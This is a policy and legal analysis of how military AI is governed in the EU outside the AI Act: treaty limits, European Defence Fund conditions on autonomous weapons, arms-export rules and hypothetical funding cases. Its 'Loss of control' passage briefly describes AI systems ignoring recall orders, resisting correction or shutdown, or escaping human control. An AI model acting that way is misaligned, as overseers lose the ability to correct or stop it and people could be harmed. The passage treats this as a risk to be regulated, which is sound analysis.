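# Governance of military AI in the European Union outside the AI Act

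## What the AI Act leaves out and what applies instead

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by or for armed forces, from software that plans deliveries of spare parts to weapons that select their own targets. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), covers hiring, policing, medicine and most other fields but excludes military AI. No single EU law governs military AI in its place. It comes under the law of armed conflict, the conditions on EU defence money, national doctrine, and statements of principle that governments have adopted in NATO and elsewhere.

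The EU has no army, so its 27 member states command the forces and buy the weapons. Under the EU treaties, they take most joint decisions on defence by unanimity. *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes Russia's war on Ukraine as the first international conflict in which both sides have developed and used AI for military purposes. European governments have responded by funding military AI. In March 2024 France announced that it would redirect €2 billion of its 2024–2030 defence budget to AI. Helsing, a German company that writes AI software for weapons and battlefield decisions, raised €450 million from private investors the same year.

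### The exclusion

Article 2(3) of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the legislators' reasons from the preamble. National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and defence policy is subject to public international law, which the legislators considered "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. If a military system is used for another purpose, even temporarily, it comes under the Act, and whoever uses it for that purpose must make sure that it complies. This applies, for example, if an army lends a surveillance drone to the police or a relief agency borrows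 military mapping software after a flood.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Act's first substantive amendment, left the military exclusion in Article 2(3) unchanged, though it replaced two other paragraphs of that article and added a new one (Council of the EU, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) and postponed the duties for many high-risk civilian systems.

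Some member states, notably France, pushed for exemptions during the negotiations on the Act because they wanted as few restrictions as possible on defence AI. But one expert Clapp cites argues that the case for leaving military AI to each state alone is weakening, since the technology has effects across borders and EU governments already develop it together. Another wants the EU to write a defence framework that borrows the Act's risk tiers.

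### Kinds of military AI

Armies use AI for much more than the "killer robots" that public debate tends to focus on. Decision-support systems, for example, analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. The best-known is Project Maven, an American programme that uses machine learning to pick out what may matter in large volumes of data from drones, satellites and other sensors. People then decide what to do about it. EU governments have a smaller, similar project, AMIDA-UT, which is meant to map urban terrain quickly and identify target structures in it.

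Autonomous navigation lets a vehicle find its own way, as Sea Hunter, a US naval vessel for hunting submarines, does. This ability doesn't involve choosing whom to attack. A self-driving military supply truck raises much the same questions as a self-driving lorry on a civilian road, at least until it loses contact with its operators.

Target recognition software compares what a camera or radar picks up with patterns it has learned and returns a label, such as "truck" or "missile launcher", usually with a measure of confidence. The MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that a crew flies from the ground, uses AI in this way to identify and track targets. The crew still decides whether to fire, but the quality of that decision depends partly on the label. The software can do badly on terrain, weather or camouflage missing from its training data.

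Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, an old example, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar's emissions, then dives on the source without anyone approving that particular radar as a target. The Harpy long predates the current wave of machine learning, which shows that a weapon can be autonomous without sophisticated AI. Newer designs are harder to document. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

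These categories overlap in practice. A drone that navigates by itself, recognises vehicles and carries a warhead has every component of an autonomous weapon. The only difference may be a single step at which the software waits for a person to confirm, and an engineer can remove that step with an update. A rule based on the type of equipment will therefore fail to cover many cases.

### Humans in, on and out of the loop

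Specialists describe weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. For example, a drone's software might have just classed a vehicle as an enemy tank.

- **In the loop:** the drone sends its picture to an operator and waits. It attacks only if the operator orders it to.
- **On the loop:** the drone proceeds to attack by itself while an operator watches and can cancel, perhaps within a few seconds.
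- **Out of the loop:** the drone attacks, and no one is in a position to intervene.

If jamming cuts the radio link to a drone with a human in the loop, the drone does not fire. A drone with a human on the loop attacks unless its designers have programmed it to break off when it loses contact, because no order to cancel arrives. Weapons with a human on or out of the loop are both autonomous weapons, since they can select and attack targets without further human action.

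The labels describe a person's position, but not how much that person knows or how long they have to think. An officer who approves eighty software-generated targets in an hour, with a glance at each, still counts as being in the loop. Diplomats and lawyers use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the stronger standard that people must keep real influence over whom or what a weapon attacks. The phrase appears in the rules of the European Defence Fund (EDF), the EU programme that pays for joint defence research and development from 2021 to 2027, as a limit on which weapons the Fund may support. The operative articles do not define it, and Clapp notes that its precise meaning remains contentious.

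### The instruments that remain

The instruments that apply to military AI differ most in how easily a government or company can get out of them. Binding law applies even when a state finds it inconvenient. Funding conditions apply only to those who seek the funding, and only for the funded project. Political commitments last as long as the governments behind them want them to.

| Instrument | Kind | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
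|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding law | States, armed groups, individual soldiers and commanders | Any attack in an armed conflict | Commanders; afterwards, national and international courts | The state is liable; courts can try individuals for war crimes |
| Weapons review (Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions) | Binding law | States party to the Protocol, among them all EU members | Study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon | The state itself | The state is liable in principle; no fixed penalty |
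| EU treaties | Binding law | EU institutions and member states | Any EU measure on defence | The EU's Court of Justice, with narrow powers in foreign and security policy | The Court can annul a measure that exceeds the EU's powers |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Binding law, so far with no rule specific to autonomous weapons | Its 128 parties | Nothing yet for autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
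| EDF Regulation | Condition on money | Companies and research bodies that seek EDF grants | An application for a grant | The European Commission, through its ethics review | The Commission refuses the grant or ends it |
| National doctrine | National policy | The state's own ministry and forces | Purchase or use, as the ministry decides | The ministry; in some states, parliament | Discipline or a halted purchase, depending on the state |
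| NATO's principles of responsible use | Political commitment | Allied governments, 23 of them in the EU | Development or use of AI in defence | Each ally for itself | No legal consequence |
| European Parliament resolutions of 2018 and 2021 | Political statement | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Political criticism |
| European Defence Agency (EDA) guidance | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | A state's choice to use it | Nobody | Nothing |

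The law of armed conflict has the widest reach of the rules that apply to military AI. It is also the oldest, and it was not written with AI in mind. It applies to a missile with recognition software exactly as it applies to a rifle. That is a strength, because no government can argue that a new weapon falls outside it. However, states must work out for themselves how its general duties apply to a machine, and the state that wants to buy a new weapon also judges whether that weapon is lawful.

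Attempts to add a rule specifically for autonomous weapons have so far failed. At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but its legal status remains open. Because the CCW works by consensus, any party can hold up the result.

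Funding conditions are more specific, and a company that fails to meet them loses its grant. But they cover only a small share of military research and development. EU members and the EU together spend about €14.4 billion a year on it, by Clapp's figures, while the EDF spends roughly €1 billion. When France pays for military AI from its own budget, no EDF condition applies. Ordinary legislation can also change the Fund's terms. In September 2026 the Parliament adopted the Defence Readiness Omnibus, a package meant to speed up the European arms industry, and EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists a further simplification of how the Fund operates among the package's effects.

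Political commitments can be effective for as long as the major powers keep to them. By November 2023, 45 countries had endorsed that year's US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, reports that European governments had assumed American policy would stay within the principles the allies shared, and that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with them. According to the brief, the second Trump administration then set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy and put speed first. A European ministry that relied on the shared principles when it bought an American system has no legal claim.

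National doctrine is harder to classify as law or policy. Soldiers must obey it once a defence ministry turns it into orders, so within the armed forces it can be as strict as law. Outside them, it is a policy that the ministry can change without another government's approval.

### Three risks

Whether the instruments are adequate depends on what might go wrong. The dangers that critics of military AI raise most often are autonomous targeting, escalation and loss of control.

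**Autonomous targeting** means that a machine selects people or objects for attack and no person has real influence over the choice. It includes autonomous weapons, and also decision-support systems if the officer who approves their recommendations lacks the time or information to question them. The legal difficulty is complying with two duties under the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Recognition software can help with distinction, at least for easily recognised objects such as tanks. Proportionality requires judging the value of a particular attack at a particular moment, and it is much less clear what a machine would have to measure to do that. Clapp records both this concern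 and the reply from defenders of autonomy that machines do not panic or take revenge. A rule passes this test only if it requires real human influence over the choice of target and someone verifies that influence.

**Escalation** is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, here one that AI causes or speeds up. It could happen in two main ways. A government that can send machines in place of soldiers risks fewer of its own people, which makes it politically easier to use force. Automated systems on two sides can also react to each other so quickly that one side's defensive move sets off the other's response before anyone in either government has understood what is going on. Clapp presents both as possibilities and cites no conflict that escalated in either way. Escalation raises a different legal problem from autonomous targeting, because every strike in an escalating exchange might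 be lawful. A rule aimed at escalation would have to deal with the pace of the exchange, or with who may authorise the next step.

**Loss of control** means that an AI system acts in ways its operators do not intend and cannot stop. It ranges from a malfunction, such as a drone that ignores an order to return and keeps searching for targets, to a general-purpose system, able to plan and use other software, that resists correction or shutdown. EU institutions already treat the second possibility as real in civilian life. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a guide to the AI Act, warns that the most powerful general-purpose models could "escape human control", and the Act requires their providers to assess and reduce the risk. Armed forces are moving towards the same class of model. ICDS reports that a US presidential memorandum calls for faster military adoption of frontier AI,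 and argues that European allies need advanced models of their own.

An autonomous weapon that strikes exactly what its commander wanted is under control in this sense, although the absence of a human decision may be troubling. A logistics system with no link to any weapon can still slip out of control and leave a brigade without fuel. A single incident can also combine all three risks. For example, a patrol drone on a tense border might misidentify a civilian truck, ignore the recall order and destroy the truck, and the other side's automated batteries might open fire in return.

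## What the EU treaties allow the Union to regulate in defence

An EU rule against any of these risks would need a basis in the EU treaties. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), the Union may act only within the powers its member states have given it, and all other powers stay with them. A second treaty of equal rank, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), sets out most of the Union's powers, including those over trade, research and the internal market.

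The treaties provide for an EU defence policy, but they omit most of what makes EU law effective in other fields, above all legislation, majority votes and a court. Writers on the subject often conclude that the EU has no competence in this area. *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons* (Santopinto, 2024) states that the EU formally has none in military AI, though it can influence the field indirectly, which is a fair summary of the position in practice.

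### What the treaties rule out

Article 4(2) TEU requires the Union to respect the "essential State functions" of its members and leaves national security to each of them alone. The EU's legislators relied on it when they excluded military AI from the AI Act. But Article 4(2) alone doesn't determine whether the Union can regulate military AI, because the TEU deals with defence separately, as part of the common foreign and security policy (CFSP). Under Article 24 TEU, that policy covers "all questions relating to the Union's security", including the gradual framing of a common defence policy. Those questions could easily include how European armies use AI.

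The tighter restriction is that Article 24 of the Treaty on European Union bars governments from adopting legislative acts under the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP), which they define unanimously. The AI Act is a legislative act. The Commission proposed it, the Parliament and the Council adopted it together, and it binds companies directly. Governments alone adopt CFSP decisions, which bind only those governments. The Parliament can put questions to the Council, make recommendations and hold two debates a year, but it has no vote on the decisions.

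Some decisions under the common foreign and security policy (CFSP) need only a qualified majority, which means 55% of the member states with 65% of the population. Article 31(4) TEU rules this out for decisions "having military or defence implications". Article 42 also requires unanimity for the common security and defence policy, the part of the CFSP that deals with military missions and capabilities. A government that dislikes a decision can still let it through by abstaining and formally declaring that it will not apply the decision, but it must then not obstruct the others. The decision fails if the governments that abstain in this way represent at least a third of the member states and a third of the population. A decision on military AI could therefore pass if two or three governments abstained in this way, but it would not bind their armed forces.

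Under Article 41(2), the EU budget pays for most of the CFSP but not for operations with military or defence implications. Member states share the costs of those operations outside the budget, by default in proportion to the size of their economies. Governments have financed weapons for Ukraine through the European Peace Facility, which *Arms Supplies to Ukraine* (Sabatino, 2024) describes as an off-budget instrument. Article 41(2) does not exclude all defence spending from the EU budget, because its wording covers only operations and not, for example, developing a drone in a laboratory.

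Under Article 275 TFEU, the EU's Court of Justice has no jurisdiction over the CFSP or over decisions that governments adopt under it, with two exceptions. The Court can review sanctions against individuals and companies, and it can enforce Article 40 TEU, which prohibits the CFSP and the Union's other powers from encroaching on each other. If the Parliament and the Council passed an ordinary law that was really defence policy, a member state could ask the Court to annul it.

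According to CEJE (2024), a centre for European legal studies in Geneva, the Court has interpreted the exclusion of its jurisdiction narrowly. In September 2024 it ruled in *KS and KD*, a claim for damages by two individuals, but CEJE considers the limits of the Court's jurisdiction still undefined, particularly in the common security and defence policy. A person injured by an AI system during an EU military mission could therefore not be sure that the Court would hear their claim.

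Article 346 TFEU contains a separate exception for the arms industry. It allows a member state to take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of or trade in arms. A state may also withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests. For decades governments treated this as removing the whole defence sector from EU law. The constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog traces that belief to the failed attempt to create a European Defence Community in the 1950s. The Court's case law does not support it. Randazzo explains in *Article 346 and the qualified application of EU law to defence* that Article 346 is a derogation for exceptional situations and that a state must justify each use of it.

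The exception for arms covers only the products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958, and measures taken under it must not distort competition in products that are not specifically military. These limits are unlikely to cause difficulty for a missile's guidance software. They are much harder to satisfy for a general-purpose AI model that a ministry licenses from a civilian supplier, because the supplier sells much the same product to banks and hospitals.

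### How the Union acts anyway

The EDF avoids most of these limits because it is legally industrial and research policy, not defence policy. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of the Defence Readiness Omnibus, lists the Fund's legal bases as Articles 173, 182, 183 and 188 TFEU. Article 173 concerns industrial competitiveness, and the other three concern research. Article 183 lets the Union set the rules for companies, research centres and universities taking part in its research programmes. Because these are ordinary EU powers, the Parliament had a full say in the Fund's rules, no single government could veto the Article 173 measures, and the Court can review the result.

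But the same articles restrict what the Union can do with the Fund. Article 173 TFEU permits measures in support of industry, "excluding any harmonisation of the laws and regulations of the Member States". The Union can therefore refuse to fund a certain kind of weapon, but it cannot use this power to make France or Poland prohibit that weapon, or to stop a company from building it with other money. Conditions on grants are the closest the EU has come to binding rules on military AI.

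### The arms-export precedent

Governments can bind themselves more tightly than this if they all agree. In 1998 they adopted a code of conduct on arms exports, and in 2008 they replaced it with a CFSP instrument, the Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008). They describe it as "legally binding" in the Council's *Council Conclusions on Arms Export Control* (2025).

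Under the Common Position, a company that wants to sell military equipment abroad applies for a licence from its own government, which must assess the application against eight criteria. The government must refuse if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the equipment for serious violations of the law of armed conflict, or for aggression against another country. It then reports the refusal to the other member states. If another government receives an essentially identical application within three years, it must consult the government that refused. It may still grant the licence, but it must explain why. Article 4(2) of the Common Position leaves the final decision to each state, and Article 3 allows any state to be stricter.

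Some military AI already falls under these rules. They apply to software sent electronically as well as to shipped hardware, if the item is on the EU's Common Military List. They also apply to certain civilian technology on the EU's dual-use list, if there are serious grounds for believing that foreign armed or security forces will use it.

Governments revised the arms export criteria through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025). The new text does not mention AI, but it requires a government to refuse any export inconsistent with its obligations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and the relevant protocols. If the CCW talks produce a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, the member states that join it will have to apply it to their exports, with no further EU decision needed.

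The Common Position is legally binding, but its enforcement is weak. Sabatino points out that the Commission has no power to enforce it and that nobody can challenge a national export decision under it at the Court of Justice. A working party of national officials, chaired by the EU's diplomatic service, discusses how states apply the rules but cannot overrule them. Vroege (2024), in *A constitutional perspective on EU arms controls*, finds that states have room to license exports that plainly violate international law, partly because the criteria are open to interpretation. The Centre for European Reform has argued for a supervisory body under the Commission that could refer offending states to the Court, but acknowledges that this would require treaty change.

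That leaves national courts, and Sabatino lists Belgium, France, Italy and the Netherlands among the countries that allow them some oversight of export decisions, while others allow none. The Dutch courts have gone furthest, in a case about F-35 fighter jet parts that the Netherlands exported to Israel. Dutch law forbids export licences that would conflict with the country's international obligations. The Dutch Supreme Court held that these obligations include the Common Position and serve partly to protect individual civilians from becoming victims of the weapons.

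The ruling of October 2025 went partly in the Dutch government's favour. Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court overturned the appeal court's judgment and ordered the minister to reassess the licence. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the judges found no general duty to reopen a licence when new information appears, but a government that chooses to do so must apply the Common Position's criteria. The court gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence. The export remained prohibited afterwards, according to *Crucial victory*, a statement by PAX, one of the organisations that brought the case.

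The case shows that a CFSP instrument can have legal force without the Court of Justice, but that force depends heavily on national law. The Dutch judges could rely on a domestic decree that refers to international obligations. In a country without such a rule, or without access to the courts, the same instrument may be little more than a commitment between governments.

### What the Union could adopt for military AI

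The most direct option is a CFSP decision modelled on the Common Position. Article 29 TEU allows the Council to define the Union's approach to a "thematic" matter and obliges member states to bring their national policies into line. Governments could agree, for example, on the questions every ministry must answer before it fields a decision-support system, and on a duty to tell one another when they reject a product as unsafe. This would need no treaty change, but it would require unanimity. Santopinto observed in 2024 that several governments had no intention of changing their position on autonomous weapons, and that the Council had not even adopted a definition of them. The decision would also be as difficult to enforce as the Common Position.

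Rules for the EU's own military missions would be easier to justify, because the Council already has to approve each mission unanimously. Article 42 TEU provides for missions outside the Union for peacekeeping, conflict prevention and international security, and Article 43 adds tasks for combat forces in a crisis. When the Council sets up a mission, it defines its objectives, scope and the "general conditions" for carrying it out. It could use those conditions to prohibit autonomous weapons or to require officers to record why they accepted a target software recommended. The Political and Security Committee, in which the member states are represented, already exercises political control over missions and could ask for those records.

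However, such rules would apply to few soldiers. The Union relies on capabilities that member states provide, so any AI on an EU mission comes with the national forces that use it. Those forces would have to follow the mission's rules during the mission but could return to national rules afterwards. The Council's conditions would not affect how a member state defends its own territory or fights alongside NATO allies. The conditions might still be useful as a trial, since armies that had worked out procedures for a mission would find it easier to keep using them.

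The EU could use procurement rules to influence what armies buy. It already has a directive on how defence ministries award contracts, and an amendment could require them to ask for test results or for evidence that operators can switch a system off. The legal basis for this is uncertain. Meershoek (2022) argues that the existing directive rests on the wrong legal basis, given its centre of gravity and the boundary in Article 40 TEU. If that is right, adding rules about weapons would make the problem worse. Attaching conditions to EU money for joint purchases would be legally safer. Torregrosa Basco (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, a paper for the European army commanders' organisation Finabel, notes that the EU's SAFE instrument for joint procurement includes AI. A condition in SAFE would apply to finished systems as well as research, but only to systems that governments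 buy with the EU's help.

An internal-market law under Article 114 TFEU would be the most powerful instrument, because it can harmonise national rules and the Court can enforce it, but it would also be the most open to challenge. Two existing laws give the idea some support. A 2009 directive regulates the movement of weapons between member states as a matter of trade, although Vroege describes it as purely procedural, because it simplifies licensing and contains no common criteria for judging risks. REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, also applies to arms manufacturers, although a member state may exempt particular substances in specific cases where its defence requires it.

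REACH is an interesting model for military AI because, unlike the AI Act, it applies to defence companies unless a government grants an exemption. But recent policy has moved away from this model. In 2025 the Commission found that member states had used the chemicals exemption too restrictively for the arms industry's needs, and proposed to widen it.

Even a successful internal-market law would probably not govern when commanders use a military AI system, though it might set standards for testing and documentation before a company sells one. Torregrosa Basco similarly argues that the EU could use its powers over research, trade and the internal market to regulate the development of military AI and its entry into the market, but that a comprehensive act also covering deployment would likely need a treaty change. On exports, Vroege argues that the Union should rely on its trade powers as well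 as the CFSP, which would allow more detailed rules that courts could apply. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Arms export controls, European cooperative programmes and Strategic autonomy* (2026) still describes arms exports as a national responsibility under the current treaties.

### The case for a military AI framework with risk tiers

In 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, the Brussels think tank CEPS made the best-known proposal for going further. It called for an EU framework, based on the Act's risk tiers, to guide how defence institutions and companies develop, buy and use military and dual-use AI. Its main argument was that the EU was spending almost €8 billion on AI and other advanced defence technologies between 2021 and 2027 while leaving regulation of the most dangerous uses to national governments or, at worst, to the industry.

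The AI Act bans practices with unacceptable risk, such as certain forms of manipulation. High-risk systems must pass checks before and after they go on the market. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be transparent, and minimal-risk systems have no special obligations. CEPS did not assign military systems to these tiers. Torregrosa Basco, who takes up the idea, would use the top tier for a possible ban on autonomous weapons and apply the framework from research to deployment. A decision-support system for targeting might then count as high-risk, and software for ordering spare parts as minimal-risk. Drones would be harder to classify, because a software update could move one into the banned tier.

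CEPS conceded that defence is not an EU competence, but argued that the Union had found ways around this in its response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That response does not show that the Union can regulate military AI, because most of these measures pay for weapons, either through industrial programmes or through a fund outside the budget that all governments agreed to. None of them lets the Commission inspect an army's software or fine its supplier. Governments could put the risk tiers into a CFSP decision without changing the treaties, but they would have to leave out the supervision and penalties that give the AI Act much of its force.

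Military effectiveness is a more serious difficulty, and CEPS also partly concedes that requirements such as human oversight may often be unworkable for systems that operate autonomously or in classified settings. Secrecy is a legal problem as well as a practical one, because Article 346 allows a state to withhold information that it considers essential to its security. An outside body might therefore never see the test results on which a risk classification depends. Fear of falling behind is another difficulty, and Santopinto judges that EU governments are not prepared to give up the strategic advantages of military AI.

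Torregrosa Basco replies that regulation would support Europe's competitiveness while keeping military AI within humanitarian law, but offers little evidence that it would help competitiveness. Experience with arms exports provides a better argument for common rules. When several countries build a weapon together, the strictest of them can delay the others. Vroege gives the example of German re-export controls, which delayed other governments that wanted to send their Leopard tanks to Ukraine. Two countries that jointly develop an armed drone could face a similar dispute if only one of them accepts autonomous attack. Common rules, whether strict or not, would settle such disputes before the partners had spent the money.

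EU rules on military AI could duplicate NATO's work. Most EU members belong to the alliance, which adopted its own AI strategy in 2021 and set up a review board to develop a certification standard. An army subject to both sets of requirements might find that a system it could use with American forces did not meet the European rules. Article 42 TEU requires EU defence policy to respect member states' NATO obligations and to be compatible with alliance policy, but it does not require the EU to leave military AI to NATO. CEPS argued that NATO's strategy might be difficult to implement and that there was no EU-wide legal framework to fall back on. An EU framework could reduce duplication by adopting NATO's technical tests where they exist and adding its own legal duties, which would also apply to the four EU members outside the alliance.

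## Autonomous weapons that EU funds may not pay for

Under Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the European Defence Fund may not support the development of "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control". That control must cover "selection and engagement decisions", meaning the choice of a target and the decision to attack it. The exclusion applies only to weapons "when carrying out strikes against humans", and the Fund may still support early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes".

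Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls the Regulation the first legally binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Turek, a data protection lawyer at the European Parliament, wrote the paper in a personal capacity for Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons. All 27 EU governments voted for the Regulation in 2021, including some that had argued in international talks that special rules on autonomous weapons that target people were unnecessary or unworkable.

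Like the Fund's other conditions, Article 10(6) restricts only funding, so member states remain free to develop, buy and use the same weapons.

### What each phrase covers

Article 10(6) begins with a more general exclusion, for products and technologies that "applicable international law" prohibits. No treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as a class, so this exclusion has little effect on them for now. But the Regulation's preamble, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* (2021), makes the eligibility of new defence products "subject to developments in international law". If the CCW talks produced a ban that bound the member states, the Commission would have to apply it to EDF proposals without waiting for an amendment to the Regulation.

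Turek infers from the separate sentence on autonomous weapons that EU lawmakers considered existing international law insufficient. That is plausible, but lawmakers also write explicit rules just to remove doubt, and a government can accept a condition on a shared budget without conceding that the law of armed conflict has a gap.

**"Development"** in Article 10(6) includes research and upgrades to existing products. The provision applies both to the Fund's research actions, which aim at new knowledge, and to its development actions, which create new products or upgrade existing ones. A consortium therefore cannot avoid it by calling its project research. Adding an autonomous attack mode to an existing drone would also count as development.

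It is harder to tell whether components are excluded. The exclusion based on international law covers "products and technologies", while the one on autonomous weapons mentions only weapons. Software that recognises people in drone footage is not a weapon, and a rescue service could also use it. A consortium could argue that Article 10(6) does not apply to such software, even if the software's most likely buyer makes munitions.

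The Regulation does not define **"lethal"**. Its ordinary meaning excludes jammers and devices that only stall an engine. It probably includes a weapon that targets equipment but carries a warhead that can kill, such as the Harpy, which attacks radars. The word's exact scope matters little, because the later phrase about strikes against humans is narrower.

The phrase "without the possibility for" has more effect on what the Fund can support. Many weapons will have several modes, and an operator might steer a munition by hand on one flight and let it find and attack targets on its own on the next. On a lenient reading, the manual mode is enough to avoid the exclusion, because the design makes human control possible. On a stricter reading, human control must be possible "when carrying out strikes", including at the moment of attack. A munition that flies out of radio range and attacks on its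 own would then be excluded, whatever other modes it has.

The stricter reading fits the sentence at least as well, and it gives the exclusion a purpose. Under the lenient reading, a manufacturer could qualify for funding by adding a manual mode that nobody expects to use. But even the stricter reading does not require a person to approve each attack. A supervisor who can cancel an attack might be enough, if they have enough time for their control to be "meaningful".

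A test based on possibility has a practical advantage because the Fund pays for designs years before any army uses them. Nobody can check at that point how a future commander will behave, but the Commission can read a technical description and see whether the design gives an operator a working way to intervene.

The Regulation's phrase "selection and engagement decisions" does not make clear whether a weapon is ineligible for funding when human control over either decision is missing, or only when control over both is. The difference matters when software picks the target and a person only approves the attack, because that person controls the engagement but has little influence over the selection. This ambiguity mostly does not affect decision-support systems, since software that sends recommendations to a headquarters is not itself a weapon.

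**"Strikes against humans"** excludes attacks on objects such as ammunition stores, radars and uncrewed boats. It is less clear whether the phrase covers attacks on objects with people inside. Turek connects it with concern about weapons whose target profiles represent people. A target profile is the pattern that a weapon's sensors are set to detect, such as the heat and outline of a human body. The International Committee of the Red Cross, among others, wants to ban autonomous weapons of this kind. If the phrase refers only to the target profile, it does not cover a munition that recognises tanks, even though the munition will kill the crew.

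One could also argue from the effect on victims that an attack on a crewed tank is an attack on its crew. The word "against" suggests aim rather than effect, but this favours the profile reading only slightly, because an army that fires at a tank usually means to stop its crew too. Turek warns that concerns about autonomous weapons aimed at people go further than the Regulation's wording, and she does not want lawmakers to treat that wording as an end point.

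The allowance for early warning systems and countermeasures is the least settled part of the sentence. An early warning system detects an attack and raises an alarm, so the exclusion would hardly apply to it anyway. Countermeasures can include weapons, such as a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Turek treats the allowance as an exception to the prohibition. If so, it might even cover a sentry gun that fires by itself at people who approach a military base. On a more cautious reading, "without prejudice" only confirms that ordinary defensive systems remain eligible. Requiring a defensive purpose doesn't settle the matter, because an army can mount the same gun on a vehicle and use it in an offensive.

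### How the wording changed

According to Turek, the Commission's original proposal mentioned autonomous weapons only in the preamble, which explains a law but does not create obligations. Parliament added an exclusion to the articles, and the final text narrowed it in several places.

| | Commission's proposal | Parliament's first amendment | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Preamble only | Articles | Articles, repeated in the preamble |
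| Effect on funding | Depends on developments in international law | Exclusion | Exclusion |
| What the weapon lacks | "Any human control" | "Meaningful human control" | "The possibility for meaningful human control" |
| Decisions | Engagement | Selecting and attacking | Selection and engagement |
| Targets | Any, if the strike is lethal | "Individual targets" | Humans |

The Commission's wording would have excluded very little from funding. It applied to products "specifically designed to carry out lethal strikes without any human control", and an operator who pressed a button without looking at the screen would arguably have exercised some control. Even for weapons without any human control, the proposal made eligibility depend on future international law. Parliament's amendment closed both gaps by requiring meaningful control and applying the exclusion immediately.

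Parliament's version would have required control over "the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". The final text has no equivalent of "individual", so an operator might approve a group of targets at once, for example by authorising several munitions to attack every armed person in a wood. The Commission could still decide that such control is not meaningful, but the word "individual" would have made that conclusion hard to avoid.

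Adding the words "the possibility for" exempted weapons that can attack without human control, as long as their design also permits control. Limiting the ban to attacks on humans probably exempted more weapons than that addition did. Parliament's wording would have required human control for a munition that finds and attacks radars or empty vehicles by itself, but the EDF can now fund one without any. The final text also allows funding for defensive countermeasures.

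This history makes it difficult to argue that Article 10(6) still covers everything in Parliament's amendment. It is weaker evidence about intermediate cases, such as the crewed tank, because Turek records the changes in wording but not the negotiators' reasons for them.

### Three hypothetical proposals

A loitering munition, such as the Harpy, circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose a consortium asks the EDF to pay for one that can attack soldiers. Its software marks possible targets on a screen, and the munition strikes only after an operator has looked at the picture and confirmed the target. If the radio link fails, the munition flies to a safe place and lands.

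This proposal should be eligible. The munition cannot attack without further human action, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, and the operator can refuse any strike. Its eligibility would be in doubt only if the design made refusal unrealistic, for example by giving the operator two seconds and a blurred image. The consortium could reply that the Regulation requires only the possibility of control. The Commission would then have to decide whether control that few operators could exercise in practice is "meaningful".

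The consortium might then add an autonomous mode in which the munition searches an area and, without contacting the operator, attacks any military vehicle it recognises. Whether EU funds could pay for this depends on two disputed phrases.

| | Manual mode is enough | Control must be possible at the moment of the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a crewed vehicle is a strike on an object | Eligible | Eligible |
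| Attack on a crewed vehicle is a strike against humans | Eligible | Not eligible |

This munition would be ineligible for the Fund only if both stricter readings applied. The consortium could improve its chances by adding a link that lets the operator cancel an attack. It could also promise that the munition will attack only uncrewed vehicles, but recognition software would struggle to tell from the air whether a truck has a driver. The software might also need little more than new training data to recognise soldiers as well as trucks. A proposal to retrain it in this way with EDF money would fail under the stricter reading of "possibility", but Article 10(6) does not cover retraining that an army pays for after the project has ended.

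The third proposal is for an interceptor drone that detects hostile drones and rams them without human approval. It would be eligible on almost any reading, since its targets carry no people and it is also a defensive countermeasure. This is sensible because attacking drones may arrive in numbers and at speeds that leave no time to approve each interception, and the main danger to people comes from falling debris. Eligibility is less clear if the interceptor can also bring down crewed helicopters. Attacking one is arguably a strike against humans, so eligibility would then depend on how far the allowance for countermeasures extends.

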